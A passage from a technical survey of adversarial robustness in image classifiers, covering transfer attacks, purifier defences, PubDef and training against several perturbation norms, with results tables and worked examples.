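- Test transfer between a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, to separate the effect of training from that of architecture.
- Divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target.

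The table shows how much the first two controls matter. Each figure is the average success rate, in percent, on three undefended networks, with an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

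The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% doesn't prove that distortion caused the difference, because any attack gets weaker with a quarter of the budget. PGD's result also suggests that the size of a perturbation matters less than its pattern, since the three networks still classified about 94% of PGD's images correctly at the same 16/255 budget as OPS. A more direct test would add each perturbation to a different image, which would keep its size and texture but not its targeting of the original image.

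The last control gives a normalised transfer rate:

normalised transfer rate = transfer success on the target / white-box success on the target

Suppose a transferred attack succeeds on 12% of images against one target, and a white-box attack succeeds on 30%. The rate is 12/30 = 0.4. A second target, on which the transferred attack succeeds on 40% of images and the white-box attack on 100%, has the same rate. The rate is useful for assessing whether two models share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the second target fails more than three times as often as the first.

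The rate also depends on the strength of the white-box attack. If a better white-box attack broke 48% of images on the first target, the rate would fall to 0.25 with no change in transfer. A rate above 1 is a sign that the white-box search was weak.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on four adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 500 images and a budget of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of attacks crafted on each surrogate (row) that succeeded against each target (column), with white-box results in brackets.

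| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (32.2) | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | (14.2) | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | (42.0) | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | (32.4) |

Transfer succeeded on 5.8% of images on average. The normalised rates range from 0.10 to 0.32 and average 0.18. Transfer was also weak between the standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, so sharing an architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer well. PGD examples from the standard version succeeded against the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, and transfer in the other direction succeeded on 5.6%.

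Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives networks a shared weakness. For this ResNet-50, whether the results support that conclusion depends on the normalisation. Adversarial examples made on it fooled the three other adversarially trained networks on an average of 4.5% of images, slightly less often than they fooled its standard twin. Normalising by white-box PGD success reverses the order, giving about 0.14 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.06 for the standard twin, because white-box PGD fools the standard twin every time.

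They support the conclusion with sensitivity maps. A classifier's map marks each pixel value as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient is tiny. The similarity of two maps is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, (+1, 0, −1, 0) and (+1, 0, 0, −1) each have two nonzero entries and share one of them, so their similarity is 0.5. The maps of adversarially trained classifiers resembled one another, while similarities involving a standard network were close to zero. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' earlier finding that attacks transfer better when gradients align.

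### Purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same undefended ResNet-50. Three use simple filtering or compression, and five use diffusion models, which add noise to the image and then remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

The attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a surrogate purifier and the classifier together, averaging five gradients per step to allow for randomness. The main surrogate is DDIM, a diffusion purifier that needs only three denoising steps, so computing gradients through it is practical. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent at 4/255.

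| Target purifier | PGD on the classifier alone | PGDTransfer through a mean filter | PGDTransfer through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 100.0 (white-box) | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
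| SSNI | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

The published average success rate for DDIM is 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier. Over the eight purifiers, the average is 79.5%, compared with about 16% for PGD on the classifier alone. Picking one of the eight at random for each image would leave the expected success rate at 79.5%.

Errors that the systems make without an attack account for little of this. The test was supposed to include only images that every system classified correctly, but the reported accuracy without an attack ranges from 87.0% to 97.8%. Subtracting those errors would lower the average by about 7 points. Distortion is not a good explanation either, because targeted attacks at 16/255 produced the attacker's chosen label 81% of the time.

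A more serious limit is that the attacker has the exact classifier behind every purifier and lacks only the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same classifier throughout to isolate the purifiers' effect. They point out that sharing it doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks through the mean filter rarely got past DiffPure. But that result doesn't show how well the attack would work with a different classifier behind the purifier. In their tests, PGD transferred between undefended classifiers on only 2.8% of images. The 79.5% is therefore most relevant to someone who puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier.

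The surrogate also resembled some of the targets, because DDIM used the same noise setting, 150 time steps, as four of the five diffusion purifiers. The high rates on JPEG and the filters show that the attack doesn't depend on this match, but the match may have helped against the diffusion models.

For purifiers, the sensitivity maps are less informative than the attacks. In a purifier's map, +1 marks a place where the purified image still responds to random noise, or responds unstably. Two weak purifiers that leave nearly every pixel sensitive would therefore have very similar maps, even if no particular attack worked on both.

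### Robust visual encoders

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They varied only the visual encoder, the network that turns the image into features. One encoder was a standard CLIP network, and the other three, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, were adversarially trained.

At 4/255, attacks transferred from CLIP to an adversarially trained encoder succeeded on at most 0.6% of images. Attacks transferred between two adversarially trained encoders succeeded on 6.0% to 11.8%, compared with white-box rates of 12.8% to 13.8%. These normalised rates, between 0.43 and 0.91, are much higher than those for the classifiers. However, all three encoders have the same architecture, and the rest of the system is identical.

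The white-box attack also looks weak. It broke the undefended CLIP system on only 35.0% of images at 4/255 and 39.6% at 16/255. At 16/255, attacks computed on TeCoA fooled the SimCLIP system more often than its own white-box attack did (34.8% against 33.2%, a normalised rate of 1.05). A stronger white-box attack would probably lower all the normalised rates, so they are weak evidence of how much the encoders have in common.

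### The forecast about stronger attacks

Wang, Zheng and colleagues predict that as attacks improve, defences that now seem stronger than purifiers may also fail as a group, but they measured such broad failure only among purifiers. Among adversarially trained classifiers, attacks that fooled one network also fooled the others on about 6% of images.

The purifiers give some reason to take the forecast seriously, since most looked strong until someone attacked them through a suitable surrogate. Transfer among the adversarially trained classifiers also rose to 37.2% at 16/255, but because of a larger budget, not a better attack. At 4/255, OPS did no better on these networks than plain PGD (5.9% against 5.8%).

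The targets' robustness also limits how many more failures better transfer could cause. If every white-box success of PGD in the classifier test transferred, the four networks would fail on 14% to 42% of the images. Stronger white-box attacks would raise that limit somewhat, but AutoAttack lowered the claimed accuracy of most adversarially trained networks by only 2 to 6 points. At 4/255, these classifiers therefore seem unlikely to lose as much accuracy as the purifiers did.

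### Robust models as surrogates

Awad and colleagues asked whether adversarial training makes a network more useful to an attacker. They adversarially trained 36 architectures at a budget of 2/255 and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer test, they used both versions of four small networks as surrogates and both versions of eight larger ones as targets.

The attack was MIG, which adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. It was applied to 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and adjusts for errors made before the attack.

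| Surrogates → targets | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under transfer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained → standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better on average against both kinds of target. Their advantage against standard targets was modest and had exceptions. For example, attacks from the standard DenseNet121 lowered the accuracy of the larger standard DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks from the adversarially trained DenseNet121 lowered it only to 12.0%. Architecture also mattered, since the standard EfficientNet-B0 was a slightly better surrogate against standard targets than the adversarially trained DenseNet121.

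Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. On a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feathers and background. A few pictures like this can illustrate the explanation but not test it.

The two papers seem to disagree about how vulnerable adversarially trained networks are to attacks transferred from one another. Awad and colleagues found that transferred attacks made about 80% of correct answers wrong, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that they succeeded on 5.8% of images. Much of the difference comes from the perturbation budget. At 16/255, PGD transferred on 37.2% of images in the second paper and OPS on 48.5%. Awad and colleagues also attacked at eight times the budget used in training. Their adversarially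 trained targets kept only 6% to 13% accuracy under a white-box attack at 5/255, so they had little robustness left at 16/255.

The papers' results also seem to conflict on transfer from adversarially trained surrogates to standard targets. These attacks succeeded on only 5.6% of images in the ResNet-50 test at 4/255, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time at 16/255. In both papers, transfer was weakest from standard surrogates to adversarially trained targets.

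An adversarially trained surrogate is less clearly the right choice for an attacker with a small perturbation budget and a good attack. At 4/255, OPS examples from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 2.2% of images, while those from the standard ResNet-50 fooled other standard networks on 14.3%. The targets differ, but the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained surrogates helped a simple attack and weakened a well-optimised one.

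### PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues designed a defence, PubDef, specifically for transferred attacks. They assume that the attacker can download any public model for the same task, but cannot train a model or send many queries to the target. The attacker picks one of 24 public models as a surrogate and one of 11 attack algorithms, which gives 264 possible combinations.

Defending against transferred attacks can be treated as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a model and the attacker chooses a surrogate. Suppose model A keeps 90% accuracy against attacks from surrogate 1 and 50% against those from surrogate 2, while model B does the reverse. A defender who always uses A gets 50% once the attacker finds out and switches to surrogate 2. A defender who picks A or B with equal probability for each input gets 70% on average, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. On CIFAR-10, with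 PGD attacks from four surrogates and one model trained against each surrogate, the best random mixture of the models kept 73.0% accuracy.

Training a single model against all four surrogates worked much better, with accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% against each. The training loss is

L(x, y) + π₁ L(x₁, y) + … + πₙ L(xₙ, y)

where xᵢ is the image altered by attack i and πᵢ is that attack's weight. No known efficient method finds the best weights for both sides of this larger game. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore use simple rules, such as picking one attack at random at each training step.

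To choose the training surrogates, they group public models into those trained normally, against ℓ∞ attacks, against ℓ2 attacks or against corruptions such as blur. They take one model from each group, usually the most robust, and may swap it for another in the same group whose attacks still work well. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have no ℓ2 group because too few such models were public. Training uses only PGD examples, which can be computed in advance because they don't depend on the model being trained.

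The table gives accuracy in percent without an attack, followed by accuracy under the most successful of the 264 attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained network of the same architecture | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.5 / 62.3 |

The ImageNet comparison, 62% against 36%, may exaggerate PubDef's advantage. The baseline, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, is also one of the 24 surrogates. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues excluded it when testing the baseline, the 36% could come from attacking the network with its own gradients, which is a white-box attack. The CIFAR-100 comparison has the same problem. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline is not a surrogate, PubDef leads by 20 points.

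PubDef also withstood most attacks that it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy under the strongest of all 264 attacks was only 1.7 points lower than under the training attacks on CIFAR-10, 1.8 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. One reason may be that attacks from similarly trained surrogates resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from different ℓ∞-trained networks had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, which was higher than the similarity between perturbations from different groups of surrogates.

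An unlisted surrogate could be more dangerous if its training resembles none of the groups. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the best attack fell by 28.5 points when Sitawarin and colleagues left the ℓ2 model out of training, and by 31.7 points when they left out the corruption-trained model. They acknowledge that a well-funded attacker might bypass the defence by training a private surrogate, perhaps using the target to label the data. The attack list also predates OPS and MEF, which did much better than older methods in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

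White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. PubDef is also highly vulnerable to attackers who can query it. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained baseline. Adding random noise to PubDef's inputs raised its accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%. However, Square Attack was not adapted to the noise, and an attacker could average repeated queries to reduce the noise's effect.

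### Choosing between the two threat models

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box testing leads defenders to give up accuracy for protection against an attacker they may never face. In their comparison, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 to 17 points, while PubDef lowered it by 0.2 to 5.3. Many operators would reject the loss from adversarial training and leave their model undefended, and the best transferred attack would then reduce its accuracy to zero.

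White-box testing has the advantage of not depending on a guess about the attacker's surrogate. True robust accuracy accounts for transferred attacks too, whereas PubDef's 88.6% could fall if the attacker used a different surrogate. The 88.6% is also measured under the strongest single attack, so an attacker who chose the most effective of several attacks for each image would probably lower it further.

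The choice depends mainly on whether the operator can enforce the assumptions. PubDef suits a login system that keeps its weights on a server and locks an account after a failed attempt. It is a poor choice for a spam filter that lets senders retry without penalty, or for a model installed on customers' phones, where someone can extract the weights. The attacks on private purifiers in front of a known classifier showed that keeping only part of a system secret may not be enough. Even an operator who can meet all the conditions needs the white-box result, because it shows how much accuracy would remain if the weights leaked.

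## Robustness to several families of attack

Nearly all the tests so far limited the attacker to one kind of change, usually a small ℓ∞ perturbation. An attacker could also change a few pixels by a large amount, rotate the image, tint it or cover a corner with a sticker. Each kind of change defines an attack family, and a model that resists one family may fail against another.

### Average, worst-case and union scores

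Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, and attack B breaks images 3 to 7, so accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B. There are three common ways to combine these results:

- The average is 55%. It fits an attacker who picks A or B at random.
- The worst case is 50%. It fits an attacker who finds the more effective attack and uses it on every image.
- The union robustness is 30%, because only images 8, 9 and 10 withstand both attacks. It fits an attacker who picks the better attack for each image.

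If Sᵢ is the set of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack i, then for k attacks and n inputs

average = ( |S₁| + … + |S_k| ) / (k · n)

worst case = min over i of |Sᵢ| / n

union robustness = |S₁ ∩ … ∩ S_k| / n

The union score is at most the worst-case score, which is at most the average. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider the union the more natural measure for security, since an attacker can use a different attack on each input. Some papers also call the union score "worst-case", so readers need to check which score a paper reports.

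The union score depends on how much the attacks overlap. If A and B had broken different images, only one of the ten would have survived, and if A had broken only images that B also broke, five would have survived. The two accuracies alone are therefore consistent with a union score anywhere from 10% to 50%, so an evaluator needs the result for each image.

Adding a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average to 70% and leave the union at 30%. Evaluators can therefore raise or lower the average by choosing which attacks to include, but adding an attack can never raise the union score.

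### Why robustness in one norm need not carry over

Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 reaches a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of that radius. The change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the usual budget of 0.5, and an ℓ1 length of about 96, eight times a common budget of 12.

Sparse changes can exceed the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can change twelve values from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is about 32 times larger than that limit. None of these three budgets contains another, so training against one leaves many of the changes the others allow untested.

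Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested five CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The networks kept 51% to 66% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and 59% to 67% under ℓ2 attacks, but only 5% to 11% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12.

In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a smaller drop, having used the automated testing framework Auto-ART on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. On average, accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the most damaging norm than under ℓ∞ attacks, and accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ attacks. The gap between the average and the worst norm is therefore 11.2 points, although the abstract gives it as 23.5.

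The 23.5 points probably understate the problem. The five networks Croce and Hein tested scored 46 to 58 points lower under ℓ1 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks. One of them, the large WideResNet of Gowal and colleagues, is also among Talluri's ten. Talluri used ℓ1 budgets of 10 or less and an older ℓ1 attack, EAD, while Croce and Hein used APGD.

### A task on which no classifier resists both attacks

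Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to two families of attack can conflict, no matter how good the training is. Their proof uses an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and many weak features, which are each only weakly correlated with y.

For example, suppose the strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.02y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 0.04, and the ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 2.

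A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.04 are too small to affect it. But the ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to change that feature from +1 to −1.

A classifier that adds up the weak features is instead robust to the ℓ1 attacker and vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker. Without an attack, the sum averages 200y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. The ℓ1 attacker can move the sum by only 2, but the ℓ∞ attacker can move it by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, which takes the average from 200y to −200y.

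No classifier avoids this problem. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of an input with label +1 by 0.04, and the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input with label −1. In both cases the strong feature is then +1 with 95% probability and the weak features average −0.02. The two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier's accuracy on the first equals its error rate on the second. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

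Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and translations, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They don't claim that the conflict must be as severe for real images, which are far more complicated than this task.

Tramèr and Boneh found a much milder conflict on CIFAR-10. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8 kept 66.2%. Without any conflict, a single network could have reached a union score of 66.2%, but the best network trained against both attacks reached 61.1%. That network scored 100% on its training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that such networks memorise more because they fail to find features that resist both attacks.

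### Training against several norms

The 61.1% came from Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy, which runs one attack per norm on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss. Their "avg" strategy trains on all the results. If the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks reach losses of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 on an image, "max" uses only the ℓ∞ result, while "avg" uses all three. Both strategies take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

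Each of these attacks searches its own ball without regard to the others. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which chooses among the norms at every step of a single attack:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. Take three candidate steps from there. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are the same as in PGD, and the ℓ1 step changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.
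3. Project each candidate back into the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat.

MSD's search may start with ℓ∞ steps and switch to ℓ1 steps later, but it always ends inside one of the three norm balls. Each step needs one backward pass for all three norms, so MSD takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training.

Croce and Hein's method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), leaves out the ℓ2 attack. A linear classifier shows why that can work. If its score at an input is s and its weights are w, the distance to the boundary is s divided by the largest weight in ℓ1, s divided by the sum of the weights in ℓ∞, and s/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2, with all weights taken as positive. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights,

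ℓ2 distance ≥ √( ℓ1 distance × ℓ∞ distance ).

For the earlier example with w = (1, −2, 3), the distances were 0.167 in ℓ1 and 0.083 in ℓ∞. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.118 on the ℓ2 distance, and the true distance is 0.134. If a classifier is robust within an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula implies that it is also robust to ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.61, more than the usual budget of 0.5.

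Neural networks aren't linear, so this is only a guide, but Croce and Hein found two signs that it holds approximately. When they trained with "max" or MSD, the ℓ2 attack almost never produced the highest loss. When they varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets in E-AT but kept their product constant, the networks' ℓ2 robustness curves stayed similar.

For each batch of images, E-AT runs either an ℓ1 attack or an ℓ∞ attack. It picks each attack with a probability proportional to the network's recent error rate under that attack. If the network gets 80% of images wrong under ℓ1 attacks and 40% under ℓ∞ attacks, E-AT uses the ℓ1 attack two thirds of the time. A simpler method, SAT, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

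Croce and Hein trained the same small ResNet from scratch with each method. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

| Training | Union | Average | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 6.3 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 84.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 20.9 | 40.5 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 88.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 22.1 | 48.8 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 85.9 |
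| SAT | 40.4 | 54.2 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 83.9 |
| Avg | 40.1 | 53.8 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 84.6 |
| Max | 44.0 | 53.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 80.4 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 53.4 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 81.1 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 54.2 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 81.9 |

The average and the union rank the five multi-norm methods differently. SAT ties for the best average but has one of the two lowest union scores, because its strength under ℓ1 attacks offsets its weakness under ℓ∞ attacks in the average but not in the union. "Max" has the best union score and ties for the lowest average.

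Covering all three norms reduces robustness only slightly here. The best single-norm networks score 48.1%, 68.7% and 59.5% on their own norms, so one network could reach a union score of 48.1% if the norms did not conflict. "Max" comes within about four points of that.

The three attacks also succeed on mostly the same images. If they succeeded independently on the correctly classified images, the "max" network's union score would be about 23% instead of 44.0%. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern and concluded that, on a given image, a network usually resists either every kind of perturbation or none.

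### Why published rankings of these methods disagree

Maini and colleagues' own comparison favours MSD much more than Croce and Hein's tests do. With almost the same budgets, Maini and colleagues measured union scores of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". In Croce and Hein's tests, "max" scored nine points higher and matched MSD.

One reason may be that "max" is hard to tune. Maini and colleagues tried many settings on MNIST, and "max" exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of them, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40%. A well-tuned "max" may be as good as MSD, but a researcher is less likely to find the right settings for it.

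The quality of the ℓ1 attack used in training matters too. The exact ℓ1 step changes only one pixel value at a time, which is very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, an attack that changes many values per step. A network that Maini and colleagues trained only against ℓ1 attacks kept 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, while Croce and Hein's kept 59.5%. The first network resisted the gradient-based ℓ1 attack used to train it, but gradient-free attacks broke it.

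On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh traced a failure of this kind to particular filters. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with value 0, and a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 learns filters that output zero for any pixel below about 0.3. An ℓ∞ attacker can't raise a black pixel far enough to change the filter's output. An ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels to 0.8, but the filter's derivative at 0 is zero, so PGD, which follows the gradient, doesn't find this attack.

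Networks trained with "max" or "avg" against all three norms learned the same filters. They seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut their accuracy to about 50%. Adversarial training against PGD can therefore cause gradient masking on its own, so a union score based only on gradient attacks may be much too high. Maini and colleagues included gradient-free attacks in their MNIST tests, where MSD reached 58.4%, "max" 42.1% and "avg" 34.9%.

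### Gains since 2022

In 2022, Croce and Hein briefly retrained the WideResNet of Gowal and colleagues with E-AT and reported a union score of 51.2% on CIFAR-10, the best then known. They also reported the first multi-norm results on ImageNet, where the best network, a small transformer, scored 26.7% at budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 255 in ℓ1.

Two papers from 2026 claim further progress. One of them, *Robust CurveMoE*, describes a network with several experts and a router that chooses among them for each input. Its union score is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. A router can make gradients less informative, so an independent adaptive attack would be a useful check on these gains of three to four points.

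*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method, and claims the best union accuracy for CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. One set uses 2/255 for ℓ∞, and the other uses 8/255 but raises the ℓ2 budget to 1.5. Neither matches the budgets in Croce and Hein's comparison, so the scores can't go into the same ranking. Progress is harder to follow than on RobustBench because papers reporting union scores have to use the same three budgets instead of one.

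### Rotations, warps, colours, patches and weather

Many changes that people barely notice are large in every ℓp norm. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one stripe flips every pixel between black and white, but the picture still shows stripes. An attacker can cover such changes by searching over the settings of a transformation instead of individual pixel values.

| Family | What the attacker chooses | Usual search | What the budget limits |
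|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | One angle and two shifts | Try every combination on a grid | Degrees and pixels |
| Spatial and elastic warps | A small movement for each pixel, kept smooth | Gradient steps on the movements | Size of the movements |
| Colour shift | A rule that maps each colour to a similar one | Gradient steps on the rule | Change in colour |
| JPEG | Changes to the numbers that a JPEG file stores | Gradient steps through the decoder | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ size of the changes |
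| Fog, snow and Gabor noise | The pattern behind the simulated weather or texture | Gradient steps on the pattern | Strength of the effect |
| Patches and frames | All pixel values in a small area or along the border | Random search or gradient steps | Area covered |
| Perceptual | Any pixel values | Gradient steps with a limit or penalty | Distance computed by a neural network |

Rotations and translations have so few settings that the attacker can try nearly all of them. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions, and whole-degree rotations of up to 30 degrees either way give 61 angles, for a total of 2,989 versions of each image. The attack needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

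A warp has thousands of parameters, so the attacker needs gradients to choose them. The attacker assigns each pixel a horizontal and a vertical shift, computes the warped image by blending neighbouring pixels, and differentiates the loss with respect to the shifts. A colour attack such as ReColor works similarly, but it changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way. For example, it can turn every pixel of a certain blue slightly greener.

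Tests of common corruptions also use fog and snow, but with randomly generated patterns. In the adversarial version, the attacker optimises the pattern, so the fog is thickest where it most reduces the classifier's accuracy.

Perceptual attacks try to measure size in a way closer to human judgement. LPIPS, the usual measure, feeds both images to a neural network and compares its internal responses:

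d(x, x′) = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x′) ‖₂

φ(x) is the list of the network's scaled responses to image x. The perceptual attack PPGD brings the image back within the allowed distance after each step, much like PGD. LPA, another perceptual attack, adds a penalty for exceeding that distance, much like the Carlini–Wagner attack. A perceptual budget could cover several families of attack at once, but how well it does so depends on how closely the network's responses match what people see.

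These budgets have no common unit, so we can't directly compare the size of a 30-degree rotation with that of a shift of 8/255. A family can look easy or hard simply because of the budget the evaluator chose. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks kept over 50% accuracy under elastic warps and less than 40% under JPEG attacks. In MultiRobustBench, a larger benchmark, warps were the hardest attacks to resist.

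### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

The union score assumes that the attacker uses only one family on each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who combines two families on the same image, using a share β of one family's budget and 1 − β of the other's. With β = 0.5, limits of 30 degrees and 8/255 become 15 degrees and 4/255.

Against a linear classifier, splitting the budget between attacks in two norms works no better than using the stronger attack alone. If a full ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 0.6 and a full ℓ1 attack lowers it by 0.4, half of each lowers it by 0.5. But combining noise with a rotation can lower the score more than either does alone, because the rotation changes which pixels the noise acts on.

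The table gives accuracy in percent for networks trained with the "max" strategy.

| Dataset and attacks | Better of the two for each image | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ with rotation and translation | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with rotation and translation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Tramèr and Boneh read the last row as confirming that mixing norms adds nothing. But the mixed attack still broke three more images per hundred, so either the network is not quite linear around those images or the separate attacks missed some adversarial examples. In the two rows with rotations, mixing clearly strengthens the attack, so a model with a high union score can still be vulnerable to someone who combines the same attacks.

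### Attacks the model has not trained against

Defenders can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kang and colleagues therefore designed several of the attacks in the table above, including fog, snow and JPEG, to test models that weren't trained on them. ImageNet-UA, a later benchmark, applies the same idea to ImageNet.

Croce and Hein ran eight unfamiliar attacks on CIFAR-10 networks: five from Kang and colleagues, plus patches, frames and ℓ0 attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent under five of the eight, then the average and union over all eight. Perceptual adversarial training, from Laidlaw and colleagues, trains on examples within an LPIPS budget in the hope of covering unfamiliar attacks too.

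| Training | No attack | Patches | Fog | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 8.1 | 47.3 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 81.9 | 21.6 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 59.4 | 5.1 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| ℓ1 only | 83.5 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 20.6 | 53.3 | 25.5 | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Perceptual | 82.6 | 37.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 13.7 | 33.9 | 8.0 |
| Max | 80.1 | 34.6 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.7 | 15.3 |
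| E-AT | 79.1 | 37.7 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 58.6 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 15.9 |

Training against several norms improved robustness to attacks that no norm describes. E-AT's union score is nearly twice the best score of any network trained another way. Perceptual training, which was designed for this kind of test, did only half as well as E-AT. The comparison isn't quite even, because the perceptual network is a ResNet-50 and the others are WideResNets.

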